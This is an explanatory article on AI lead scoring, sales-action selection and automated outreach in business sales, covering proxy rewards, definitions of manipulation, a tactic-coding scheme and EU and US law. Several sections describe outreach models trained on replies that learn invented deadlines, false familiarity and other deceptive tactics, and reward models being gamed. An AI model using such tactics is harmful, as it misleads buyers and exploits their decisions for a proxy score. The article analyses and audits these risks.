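# AI systems that score leads, choose sales actions and write outreach in business sales: manipulation risks, proxy failures and audits

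## How AI is used to sell to businesses

In business-to-business (B2B) sales, one company sells goods or services to another. Sellers now use artificial intelligence to rank potential customers, choose the next sales step, and write or hold the sales conversation. The software runs on top of a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which holds the seller's records of leads, contacts and deals. A lead is a person or company that might buy and that the seller has entered in those records.

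Sellers usually judge such software by conversion, the recorded step they count as success. This can be a reply to an email, a booked meeting or a signed contract, though plenty of people answer an email and buy nothing. Whichever step the seller picks, the CRM system stores little more than the fact that it happened. The entry does not show whether the buyer understood the offer, or was misled or rushed.

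### From first record to renewal

In an invented example, a software firm sells route-planning software to hauliers on three-year contracts. The operations manager of a logistics company with 40 employees downloads a guide from the firm's website and leaves an email address. The firm's CRM system creates a record and, over the next week, adds four page views and two opened emails. The logistics company then moves along the sales pipeline, the stages from first contact to signed contract and renewal.

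The first step is the lead score, a number used to rank leads. It is usually an estimate of the probability of conversion, which here means a signed contract. Suppose the firm has 5,000 open leads and enough salespeople to call 300 of them this month. A score of 0.04 ranks the logistics company 280th, so a salesperson calls it. With a score of 0.03, it would have ranked 350th and received no call. Sellers used to build such scores from hand-written rules. Many have since moved to machine-learning models that estimate each customer's likelihood of converting, according to *A Causal Approach for Business Optimization* (2022).

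On the call, the salesperson works out whether the company is worth more time. A common checklist is BANT, which stands for budget, authority to buy, need and timeline. Microsoft's *Use agents in Dynamics 365 Sales* lists the same four items among the criteria its software uses to sort leads into high, moderate and low fit.

After a demonstration, the operations manager doesn't contact the seller for nine days. A next-best-action system, software that recommends or takes the next sales step for a given buyer, then selects whether to telephone again, send a case study, offer 10% off or wait another week. In automated outreach, a language model writes the sales messages or conducts the conversations, so its text determines which savings the buyer hears about and how firm the promise sounds. When the manager writes back to ask whether the seller's software works with the company's older vehicle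 trackers, the model writes the answer, which may determine whether the company buys.

As a customer's contract nears renewal, sellers can use the same AI components to estimate how likely the customer is to leave, choose how to respond and write the email. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (Zhao, Jena and colleagues, 2025) describes a roughly similar system that LinkedIn runs for its own sales staff. The system estimates the effect of sales contact on each account, then chooses whether to boost engagement, prevent churn (the loss of a customer) or promote an upsell. It also writes an explanation of the choice for the salesperson, who still handles the conversation with the customer.

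### How the systems learn

A predictive lead score comes from a model trained on past outcomes. Engineers give the model each past lead's features (industry, headcount, pages visited) and a label y, which is 1 if the lead signed and 0 if not. The model outputs a probability p for each lead, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, commonly −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. For a lead that never signed, the penalty is 2.3 if the model predicted 0.9 and about 0.1 if it predicted 0.1, so training moves the predictions towards the frequencies in the record. Zhang (2026), in *SalesLoop*, a study of lead ranking at a car manufacturer, points out that a lead converts partly because it was promising and partly because a specialist spent time on it, so a model trained on these labels learns a mixture of the buyer's intent and the seller's effort. The model also has few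 successes to learn from, as about 1.5% of Zhang's leads converted.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of a list of right answers. The system takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and learns to take high-reward actions more often. It must sometimes try actions of unknown value to find better ones. The LinkedIn system uses a simple variant called a contextual bandit, which scores each choice by its own reward and ignores its effect on later choices. In Zhao and colleagues' design, the software estimates the reward of each of the three actions for an account, adds a random amount that is larger when the estimate is less certain, and picks the action with the highest total. The reward is +1 when the salesperson clicks through from the recommendation, −1 when the salesperson dismisses it and 0 when nothing happens, so it does not include the buyer's response.

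Tuning a language model combines the two methods. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into two steps. In the first, people pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns from their picks to give each answer a score r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so they have a 73% chance of preferring an answer that scores one point higher. In the second, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts another stage before these two, in which the model learns to follow instructions.

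The judges need not be hired raters. At Meta, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used Facebook's own audience. They collected past ads that differed only in their text, marked the wording with the higher click-through rate (clicks per view) as the preferred one, and trained a reward model on those pairs. They then tuned a language model to maximise

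r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

where x is the input, y is the ad text and KL measures how far the tuned model's output has moved from that of the model they started with. The β term acts as a leash, and the α term counters a tendency towards long ads. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, the tuned model's users got more clicks than users of a model that only imitated curated ads. A seller could run the same procedure on sales emails by marking as preferred whichever email got the reply.

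### Why a proxy objective fails

Clicks and replies are proxy objectives, measurable targets that stand in for what someone wants and can rise while what they want declines. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a proxy used in training is faulty whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective, which nobody can observe directly. Early in training this hardly shows, because the easy improvements, such as clearer sentences and the right product name, raise both. Later gains in the proxy come increasingly from outputs on which the two disagree.

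Part of the reason is selection. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 draft emails, and each score is the draft's real merit plus some error. The top-scoring draft is probably good, but it probably also has a large error in its favour, because both raise its score. That error tends to grow as more drafts are scored. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed in 2023 that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance under a better one. The textbook recommends checking the finished system with fresh human judgments and adversarial tests, because a high reward score is not enough.

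Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a stand-in for purchases, which were too sparse to give a steady signal. In sales, a purchase is in turn a stand-in for a purchase that the buyer would make with the facts in hand. More data on replies will improve a model's predictions of replies, but it won't make replies a better measure of informed decisions. The CRM system records the same 1 whether the owner of the logistics company signs after a clear demonstration or because of a deadline that the seller made up.

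### Prediction, action and trained words

Sellers and journalists use "sales AI" for systems that affect buyers in very different ways. A system that predicts who will buy is trained to predict past outcomes accurately and is not rewarded for changing anyone's mind. It can still do harm, depending on how the seller uses it. *A Causal Approach for Business Optimization* mentions "sure things", who would have converted without any contact, and "sleeping dogs", whom contact puts off. A high score does not distinguish either group from the people whom a call would help to decide.

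A system that chooses actions to increase purchases targets uplift, the change in a buyer's probability of conversion that an action causes. If a company would sign with probability 0.30 without a call and 0.32 with one, the uplift is two percentage points. Another company that goes from 0.05 to 0.15 has a much lower lead score but five times the uplift. The system is therefore built to influence buyers. It is limited to a list of actions that people wrote and can read, so they can remove "warn that the price ends on Friday" when that is false.

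A model that learns from buyers' reactions to its own words can use any sentence it is able to produce, rather than choosing from a fixed menu of actions. If invented urgency brings replies, training makes the model use it more often, even if no employee thought of it. The pressure to persuade is therefore weakest in the predictor, stronger in the system that picks actions and strongest in the model that learns from reactions. The risk of manipulation, which is persuasion that misleads people or bypasses their reasoning, rises in the same order.

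A reader cannot tell which of these a product is from its learning method alone. Zhang trains a lead ranker by reinforcement learning, but its output is still a ranking. A general-purpose language model prompted to sell has not been trained on the seller's buyers, however pushy the prompt. But a team that tries two prompts and keeps the one that gets more replies is running the reaction loop by hand, more slowly.

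### How business buyers differ

Most research on persuasion by language models concerns settings other than business sales. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of work published between January 2022 and October 2025, sorts the field into public health, politics, e-commerce, misinformation and charity, with no category for business sales.

Several people usually decide a business purchase. In the logistics company, the operations manager wants the software, the owner pays for it and the dispatchers have to use it. Persuading the manager by email is not enough to win the contract, though the manager may repeat the email's claims to the owner in good faith. Sellers know this, and one of Microsoft's sales agents lists the stakeholders in a deal with their roles and flags any who have disengaged. Employees who buy for a business are also spending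 their employer's money. This could make them more careful, because they have to justify the purchase to someone, or less careful, because the loss is not theirs.

Business contracts are long, so sellers learn the outcomes late. Zhao and colleagues separate revenue and customer loyalty, which take a long time to observe, from product use, which shows up sooner. Their system gives more weight to revenue as the renewal date approaches. Zhang's ranker for car sales waits 30 days for each round of results, but with a three-year business contract, the seller may not learn whether the customer was content until the renewal. Because such outcomes are late and rare, engineers tend to use early, plentiful ones such as clicks and replies. The earlier the proxy is measured, the more it can differ from the seller's aim.

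A large corporation has a purchasing department and lawyers who read the claims. At a company of 40 people, the operations manager probably does the buying between other jobs, with no more protection than a careful shopper has. Findings from consumer sales may therefore apply better to small firms than to large ones, but this is a conjecture that needs a trial on business buyers.

### The agents on sale in 2026

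The large CRM vendors all sell software that contacts leads by itself. *AI is turning B2B outreach into a tragedy of the commons*, an opinion piece on the technology news site The Next Web, calls such agents "normal infrastructure" and argues that cheap messages give every seller a reason to send more. Its author works for Belkins, an outreach company, and so knows the trade and has a stake in it.

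How much a person supervises the AI depends largely on settings. HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent*, a help page last updated in October 2026, describes an agent that watches companies for signals such as new funding, suggests contacts and writes to them. The seller chooses between "Review emails" and "Send without review". The seller can also let the agent decide the steps, within limits on the maximum number of emails and the minimum wait between them.

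Microsoft's Sales Qualification Agent can either research leads and draft emails for a salesperson, or contact the leads itself and hand over those that show interest and fit. An organisation can upgrade from the research mode to the autonomous one but cannot go back, according to Microsoft's *Set up and configure the Sales Qualification Agent*. Microsoft describes the autonomous mode as working "with minimal human oversight" once configured. In June 2026, it announced a preview that lets customers run the agent on a model trained on their own data (*Ensure precise customer interactions with fine-tuned Sales Qualification Agent*, 2026). The notice does not specify which data, though buyers' replies would be an obvious candidate.

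Microsoft's Sales Close Agent has a version for simple, fast deals that the company intends for "fully automating sales". The agent follows up with buyers, uses a playbook to answer objections and steers buyers to a purchase link. It passes the conversation to a human if the buyer asks or if risk thresholds are crossed. Microsoft tests whether the agent stays factually grounded and follows the playbook, and also measures replies, clicks and deals won. Microsoft provides no way for the end customer to give feedback. Its documentation calls the agent a preview, while the reseller Braintree reports general availability from June 2026.

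Salesforce's March 2026 announcement, *Agentforce Sales*, lists agents for prospecting, booking meetings, recommending next steps and preparing quotes, and promises salespeople "final approval over every agent action". That promise is harder to reconcile with how Salesforce describes its own sales work. *100 Million Missed Opportunities Later, We Found a Better Way To Sell* explains that the company used to follow up only one lead in four, because the rest scored too low to justify a person's time, and that an agent now writes to them. Microsoft also uses its qualification agent for lower-priority leads that salespeople cannot get to. A company of 40 people with a low score may now converse with an AI agent, when previously it would have heard from no one.

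Salesforce also plans a job in which one employee, paired with an agent, oversees 15,000 leads a month instead of 500. Over 21 eight-hour days, that leaves about 40 seconds for each lead.

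## Telling persuasion from manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, so every sales message is persuasion. A message is also manipulation if it misleads its reader or bypasses their reasoning, which is harder to judge. An employee who oversees 15,000 leads a month cannot think carefully about each email. A person or language model checking a sample needs a rule for classifying the same message the same way every time.

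Philosophers have not produced a rule that covers every case of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026), people apply the word "manipulation" to tactics as different as charm, exaggeration, guilt trips and nagging, and each of the main theories has trouble with some of them. Four accounts are still useful in sales because each describes a different fault that an email can have.

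### Hidden influence and faulty thinking

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly exploits a weakness in how another person makes decisions. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking what was affecting the decision. The weakness may be common to nearly everyone, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, or specific to one person, such as a particular fear. Rational persuasion offers reasons the person can examine, and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, but both happen in the open. Deception is a form of manipulation because it steers people through false beliefs without their noticing.

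Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation is covert, because the target usually notices them and they can still work, as Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics*. Susser and colleagues suspect that an obvious guilt trip is usually a covert one that failed. That doesn't fit a sales agent that sends a sixth email after a clear no. The agent is hiding nothing, yet if the buyer agreed to a meeting just to stop the emails, few people would call it persuasion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that fails in such cases.

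Some definitions of manipulation require the aim to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that they cannot see. This definition covers an assistant that secretly works for an advertiser, but it is a poor fit for sales because buyers know that a sales agent wants a sale. The agent could invent a deadline and still fall outside the definition.

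In a 1996 definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher Robert Noggle says a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it goes to something that matters little for the choice. The operations manager who believes in a made-up deadline has a false belief. If he lies awake over a fine that hauliers almost never receive, his fear does not suit the situation, even if the email described the fine correctly.

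Pressure is harder to explain in this way, so in 2025 Noggle widened the account. On the newer view, pressure works when people act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake, so all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. The sixth email is again a problem for the account, because a manager who accepts a 20-minute call to end a stream of messages may have judged correctly that the call is less of a nuisance than more emails.

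Theorists also disagree about whose standards count. Some call an influence manipulative if the manipulator thinks the belief it produces is faulty, others only if the belief is in fact faulty. The factual version is easier to use for software because a checker can look up whether a discount ends on Friday. Jones and Bergen (2024) explain in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that researchers still argue over whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all.

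### Accounts written for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Its terms are meant to apply even when no human intends to manipulate anyone.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. To find one, an engineer can draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person's state of mind. For automated outreach, such a path might be

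email → manager's sense of urgency → reply → reward.

In this framework, a system has intent if it behaves as though it were planning how its actions affect its objective. One possible check is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If the seller blocks false deadlines and the model begins to write about "the last two places" instead, the urgency was probably intentional. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Under one definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it.

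Carroll and colleagues do not claim to have a finished definition. A system may never act on an incentive, nobody has an agreed measure of intent, and any measure of harm depends on contested values. They think covertness is probably necessary, because they class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. That would make the sixth email coercion, which is too strong a term for a nuisance. For a seller, the incentive axis is the most practical, but it cannot separate good messages from bad ones, because a model rewarded for replies has an incentive to influence the buyer in every message it writes.

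*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines output as manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition does not require intent or secrecy.

They also distinguish harm to the process from harm in the outcome. A seller who misleads the logistics company damages its ability to decide, even if the software turns out to be excellent. An honest seller does no such damage, but the company may still regret the purchase if a fact neither side knew comes to light. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also treats manipulation as always harming the process but only sometimes the outcome. The EU's AI Act,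 by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where significant harm follows or is likely. The distinction matters in business sales because the two harms appear at different times. A checker can find a false statement on the day the email goes out, but may have to wait three years to learn whether the contract was bad.

### The same cases under each account

These definitions were written with individuals in mind, such as consumers, voters and chatbot users, so the verdicts below are inferences about how they apply to sales messages. The four-axes column uses the strictest reading, in which a message must meet all four to count as manipulation, and assumes a model trained to get replies.

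| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Four axes | Process harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The discount ends on Friday", and it does | No | No | No | No |
| The same words, with an invented deadline | Yes | Yes | Only if the buyer loses by it | Yes |
| An email tailored to a personality guessed from a public profile | If it plays on a weakness | If it distorts emotion or attention | Only if the buyer loses by it | Depends on the content |
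| "Following up on our call", when there was no call | Yes | Yes | Hardly, as the loss is tiny | Yes |
| True but one-sided evidence | If the gap is hard to notice | If it leaves a false belief | If the gap is hidden and costly | Some |
| A call timed for the end of the budget year | Probably not | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A high quote to a first-time owner who does not know the market price | Unclear | If the seller fosters the false belief | Depends on the comparison | Not by itself |

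A checker who sees only the email cannot tell a real deadline from an invented one, because the wording can be identical. The price list may not reveal the difference either, because a seller can end a discount on Friday and bring it back on Monday. A better question is whether the seller would refuse the discounted price on Saturday. A definition of manipulation that requires harm would also miss some invented deadlines. Suppose the company would have signed the same contract a month later anyway. It lost only the month in which it might have compared offers, so under a strict reading of that definition it was not manipulated.

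The accounts differ most over the personality email. Susser and colleagues regard psychological profiles as a serious danger because they expose an individual's weaknesses. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as the least risky of the six persuasive mechanisms they compare, and deception among the riskiest. They see no trick in promoting the train by mentioning speed to a traveller in a hurry and emissions to one who worries about the climate. But they add that profiling can make a manipulative strategy, such as frightening an anxious person, work better. Whether the email is manipulative therefore depends on how the software uses the profile. Writing three lines instead of twelve because the manager is probably busy is helpful, but opening with a driver stranded at two in the morning because the manager is probably anxious exploits a weakness.

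Opening an email with "Following up on our call" when there was no call works because people tend to feel that they owe an answer to someone they have spoken to, and a manager who takes 30 calls a week may not remember who was on them. The manager could check a diary, so the influence is arguably not well hidden, but for Susser and colleagues the attempt to hide it is what matters. The sentence makes no claim about the product, so a checker that compares emails with the product manual will pass it. To catch the lie, the checker would need the call log in the CRM system.

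There is no clear line between presenting one-sided evidence and manipulating someone. Jones and Bergen use the selective use of facts to illustrate why there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues used one-sided fact cards as the baseline in their experiments. Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, describe keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. In Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025), a seller tells a naive buyer that a house has needed no repairs in ten years, when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. Sunstein calls this deceiving without lying. Unlike an ordinary brochure, the seller's true statement creates a false belief about the very thing the buyer has to decide.

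The December call uses timing, which El-Sayed and colleagues list among the things that affect how easily people give in. But the manager knows when the budget year ends and can easily guess why the seller is calling. It is sensible for a seller to call when the customer has money to spend. The outcome may still be poor, since a department that will lose its unspent budget may spend the company's money on software it does not need.

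Whether the first-time owner is better or worse off can depend on the comparison. Suppose the software is worth £1,000 a year per vehicle to the company, the seller charges £900 and rivals charge £500. The owner gains £100 per vehicle compared with not buying, but loses £400 compared with shopping around. El-Sayed and colleagues would probably call this exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances), which they distinguish from persuasion. If the seller adds that £900 is "about what everyone charges", the case becomes simple, because that claim is false.

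### A test for one message

The cases suggest that no single definition of manipulation will work as a checking rule. One solution is to combine two definitions, either of which is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this approach to Joel Rudinow, who in 1978 defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Philosophers dislike this kind of definition because it doesn't explain what the two halves have in common, but that matters less to a checker. Anne Barnhill, whom the encyclopedia also cites, argues that in practical ethics it is often more useful to find the feature that prompted the complaint than to agree on a definition.

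Four questions cover the features that came up above:

1. Is every statement true, and does the seller hold evidence for it?
2. Do the true statements leave the buyer with a false belief that could change the decision?
3. Would the message still work if it openly explained how the seller had used what it knows about this buyer?
4. Can the buyer say no, or leave later, without a struggle?

In this check, a message counts as manipulative if it fails any one of these questions. The third question is a practical test for hidden influence. A seller could tell a buyer "We are calling now because your budget year ends in December" without harming the call, but adding "We mention breakdowns because your posts suggest that you worry easily" to an email would ruin it.

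The question is limited to what the seller knows about this buyer because ordinary haggling would otherwise fail, since no seller volunteers that it would accept 10% less. A seller who quotes £900 to everyone passes, but one whose software raises the quote because the buyer seems new to the market fails. Answering the questions doesn't require knowing what the model intended or whether the buyer ended up worse off.

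### The professional buyer

People who sell to companies have a ready objection to all this: their customers are professionals. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Trickery is not wrong in a contest that both sides have knowingly joined.
2. Business purchasing is such a contest.
3. Business buyers have the skill and the advisers to see through sales tricks.
4. The people who pay for a bad purchase are the ones who took the risk.
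5. Hard selling is therefore fair to business buyers.

The first step of the argument has respectable support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reasonable to think that misdirection in games and athletic contests is not wrong at all. Carroll and colleagues do not count an influence as manipulation when the person knows about it and accepts it. The rest of the argument holds up fairly well for some buyers. When a supermarket chain invites three firms to bid for software for 2,000 lorries, its purchasing department expects enthusiasm, flattering references and an opening price well above the final one. The department discounts all of these, and the chain's lawyers put the important promises in the contract, so marking every glowing adjective in the bids as manipulation would waste time.

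The third step fails for the company of 40 people because its operations manager may buy route-planning software only once in ten years, while the seller's model has handled thousands of such conversations. Sound arguments may not help either, since El-Sayed and colleagues do not count an argument as rational persuasion if the audience cannot understand its technical language.

The fourth step is harder to apply when buyers are spending their employer's money. If the manager buys badly, the owner and the dispatchers bear the consequences, though they never joined the contest. The manager may not have joined it either when the first cold email arrived.

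False claims that experts cannot detect undermine the third step, even for the supermarket chain. Its specialists can redo a fuel calculation, but they cannot check whether another customer is really about to take the last installation slot in March or whether the seller altered its own reliability figures. Even football, which allows feints, does not allow players to falsify the score. Expertise in the product also does not protect buyers against every appeal. Sunstein recalls a scene from the television series *Mad Men* in which Kodak's executives, moved by a speech about nostalgia, cancel their meetings with rival agencies. The scene is fictional and is not evidence about real executives, but most people will probably find it plausible.

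A buyer's competence can make manipulation worse. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect people as agents and because it replaces the choices of those who know their own situation best with the choices of outsiders. A good fleet manager knows the company's lorries and routes far better than any seller, so misleading that manager overrides the better-informed judgement. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be fully autonomous and still be a victim of manipulation, so a buyer's independence does not show that no manipulation took place.

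The professional-buyer argument is still a reason to tolerate only things that a competent buyer expects and can check, such as the flattering references sent to the supermarket chain. It does not excuse giving any buyer an invented deadline.

### Eight tactics to code

The tactic rate is the share of messages or conversations that contain a manipulative tactic. To measure it, checkers need a list of tactics with definitions short enough to remember. The eight tactics below follow from the four questions.

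| Tactic | Definition | Sales example |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | States something about the product, offer or seller that is untrue or that the seller cannot support | "You will cut fuel costs by 20%", from a seller with no data on fuel |
| Misleading omission | Leaves out a fact that the seller has, so that true statements create a false belief that matters to the decision | Gives the monthly fee but not the compulsory £6,000 installation charge |
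| False urgency or scarcity | Invents or exaggerates a time limit or a shortage | "Only two installation slots left in March", when the month is empty |
| Invented social proof | Makes up or inflates what other buyers do or think | "Most hauliers in your area have switched", when three have |
| False familiarity or impersonation | Pretends to a past contact, a relationship or an identity | "Following up on our call", when there was no call |
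| Use of a known vulnerability | Targets a weakness that the seller has learned or guessed about this buyer | Raises the quote because the owner asked what such software normally costs |
| Pressure after refusal | Keeps pushing, or pushes harder, after the buyer has said no | "Shall I tell your director that you turned down these savings?" |
| Obstruction of exit | Makes it needlessly hard to stop the messages, refuse or cancel | Lets the buyer sign up by link but cancel only by telephone, in one fortnight a year |

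Most of the names resemble terms in the literature. El-Sayed and colleagues list unsubstantiated guarantees, cherry-picking, social conformity pressure and misrepresentation of identity. Obstruction of exit is close to what Sunstein calls "sludge" and to the "roach motel" subscriptions that Carroll and colleagues describe, which are easy to start and hard to cancel.

A message can receive several codes. Checkers should code an attempt at manipulation even if the buyer saw through it, because the rate of attempts describes the seller's conduct. That rate is a poor guide to the effect on buyers, since Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict their success. For several of the codes, checkers need the seller's records, such as the price list, the installation diary and the call log.

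Under these definitions, social proof counts as manipulation only when the seller has made it up or inflated it, since, as Noggle observes, appealing to what others do is not deceptive in itself. For omissions, the checker should consider who is reading. An experienced purchasing department will ask about installation charges, but a first-time owner may not know they exist. One reminder to a manager who has not replied for nine days gets no code, because silence is not refusal.

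## Legal limits, and whether disclosure protects buyers

An invented deadline counts as manipulation under the four questions above, whoever receives it. Whether it is also illegal depends on the buyer's legal status. EU consumer law bans false claims that an offer is about to end, but a consumer is someone who buys for purposes outside their work. An operations manager who buys software for a haulage company is not a consumer. In law, the manager is a natural person (a human being rather than a company), and the company is a trader. The rules that protect them have more gaps, and some apply only to one channel, such as email.

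| Rule | Protects | Forbids or requires | What an accuser must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Any natural person | Forbids AI that manipulates or deceives people into harmful decisions | Four conditions, including significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | Forbids AI that exploits the vulnerability | The exploitation, a distorted decision and significant harm |
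| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Any natural person who deals directly with an AI system | Requires the system's provider to make sure that the person knows it is AI | That there was no clear notice and the AI was not obvious |
| EU Directive 2005/29/EC | Consumers only | Forbids misleading and aggressive practices | A likely effect on an average consumer's decision |
| EU Directive 2006/114/EC | Traders | Forbids misleading advertising | Likely deception, and a likely effect on buying or on a competitor |
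| GDPR, Article 21 | Natural persons, including at work | Requires sellers to stop direct marketing when someone objects | That the person objected |
| US FTC Act, Section 5 | Consumers, among whom the regulator counts small businesses | Forbids unfair or deceptive practices | For deception, a misleading claim or omission that matters to the choice |
| California's bot law | Any person in California, including a company | Forbids using a disguised bot online to deceive someone into a purchase | Intent to mislead about the bot, and knowing deception about the content |
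| US CAN-SPAM Act | Anyone who receives commercial email | Forbids false sender details and misleading subject lines, and requires an opt-out | The fault in the email |
| US Telephone Consumer Protection Act | People called on mobile or home telephones | Forbids sales calls in an artificial voice without prior consent | The artificial voice; the caller must then prove consent |

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

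The prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of legal analyses from the Future of Privacy Forum, puts the maximum fine for a breach at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when the output of their AI is meant for use in the EU, so a British seller whose AI agent writes to a haulier in Rotterdam must follow it.

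The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in 2025, break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and so lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.
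4. That decision causes significant harm to the person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a sales agent tells the manager in Rotterdam that only two installation slots are left in March, when the whole month is free. The first two conditions clearly hold. The third may hold if the manager signs without looking at rival products. The fourth probably does not, because the company has lost only the chance to compare offers. The Commission judges significance by how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm lasts, as it would with a bad three-year contract. But the effect on each individual must be material, so a seller who costs 15,000 buyers a little money each may escape the ban.

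Article 5 is also harder to apply to business sales, because the company pays for the contract. The article counts harm to "another person", and the Commission describes the ban as protecting natural persons. An owner who loses the family savings would presumably qualify, but it is much less clear that a loss borne only by a large company would.

A seller is not excused just because nobody told the model to lie. The Commission's examples include systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data, or learn to deceive because deception improves their performance. An email model trained on replies could do either. The Commission is more lenient about incidental behaviour, such as an occasional invented fact, if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. A company that rewards a model for getting replies and never checks how it gets them would struggle to use that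 defence.

Article 5(1)(b) is narrower, covering only weaknesses that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Over-indebtedness can count, so the provision might protect a sole trader close to bankruptcy. It doesn't cover a first-time owner just because they don't know the market price, though exploiting that ignorance could still fall under point (a) if the harm were large enough.

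The Commission says ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself. In one of its examples of manipulation, which is close to sales work, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. Even there, the ban would apply only if significant harm were likely. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective. Most of the eight tactics in the previous section would probably fall below it in a typical business sale.

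### Telling buyers that they are dealing with AI

Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires no evidence of manipulation or harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to agents that manage correspondence or negotiate contracts, including by email and telephone. They also cover dealings with someone who acts for a company, so the operations manager has the same right to know as a private customer. The agent must also disclose who it acts for.

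Whether Article 50(1) applies depends largely on how the seller configures the software. If a language model drafts an email and a salesperson properly reviews and sends it, the manager is dealing with the salesperson and the article does not apply. It is not enough that a salesperson could have reviewed the email. In HubSpot's settings, "Send without review" would therefore trigger the duty, while "Review emails" probably would not. Even then, an employee with 15,000 leads a month and 40 seconds for each might struggle to show that the review was proper.

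The duty also doesn't cover recommender systems and decision-support software that never communicate with the buyer, which include most lead-scoring and next-best-action systems. Article 50(1) doesn't require anyone to tell the logistics company that a model ranked it 280th, or that software chose to offer it a 10% discount rather than a telephone call.

The notice must come no later than the first interaction. The European Commission accepts an AI label at the top of an email, but not a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the system must also disclose that it is AI whenever the buyer asks.

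The law makes an exception where the AI is obvious, and sellers might argue that professional buyers can spot one. The Commission accepts that a specialised audience may be better informed, but it limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Its examples include code-review chatbots for software developers and internal assistants for trained staff. A cold email that reads as if a salesperson wrote it is not comparable to these.

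The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that makes the software, rather than on the seller that uses it. But a seller may become a provider if it modifies the system and puts it into service under its own name, for instance by fine-tuning Microsoft's qualification agent on its own records and rebranding it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

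The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but changed little that matters here. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and left points (a) and (b) of Article 5 unchanged. In Article 50, it rewrote only the paragraph on codes of practice. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that providers with generative systems already on the market also got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output. These marks do not replace the notice, because they are meant for software to detect and buyers cannot see them.

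### Misleading traders, and using their data

Directive 2006/114/EC protects European business buyers from misleading advertising, whether or not the seller uses AI. It defines advertising as any representation that a business makes to promote its goods or services, which covers a sales email and probably a chatbot's answer. Such a message is misleading if it is likely to deceive the people it reaches and, as a result, to affect their economic behaviour or injure a competitor.

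Under this directive, a court can order the seller to stop even without proof of loss, intent or negligence. It can also require the seller to produce evidence for factual claims, and treat the claims as false if the seller provides none. A claim like "You will cut fuel costs by 20%", from a seller with no data on fuel, is therefore much easier to challenge under the directive than under the AI Act.

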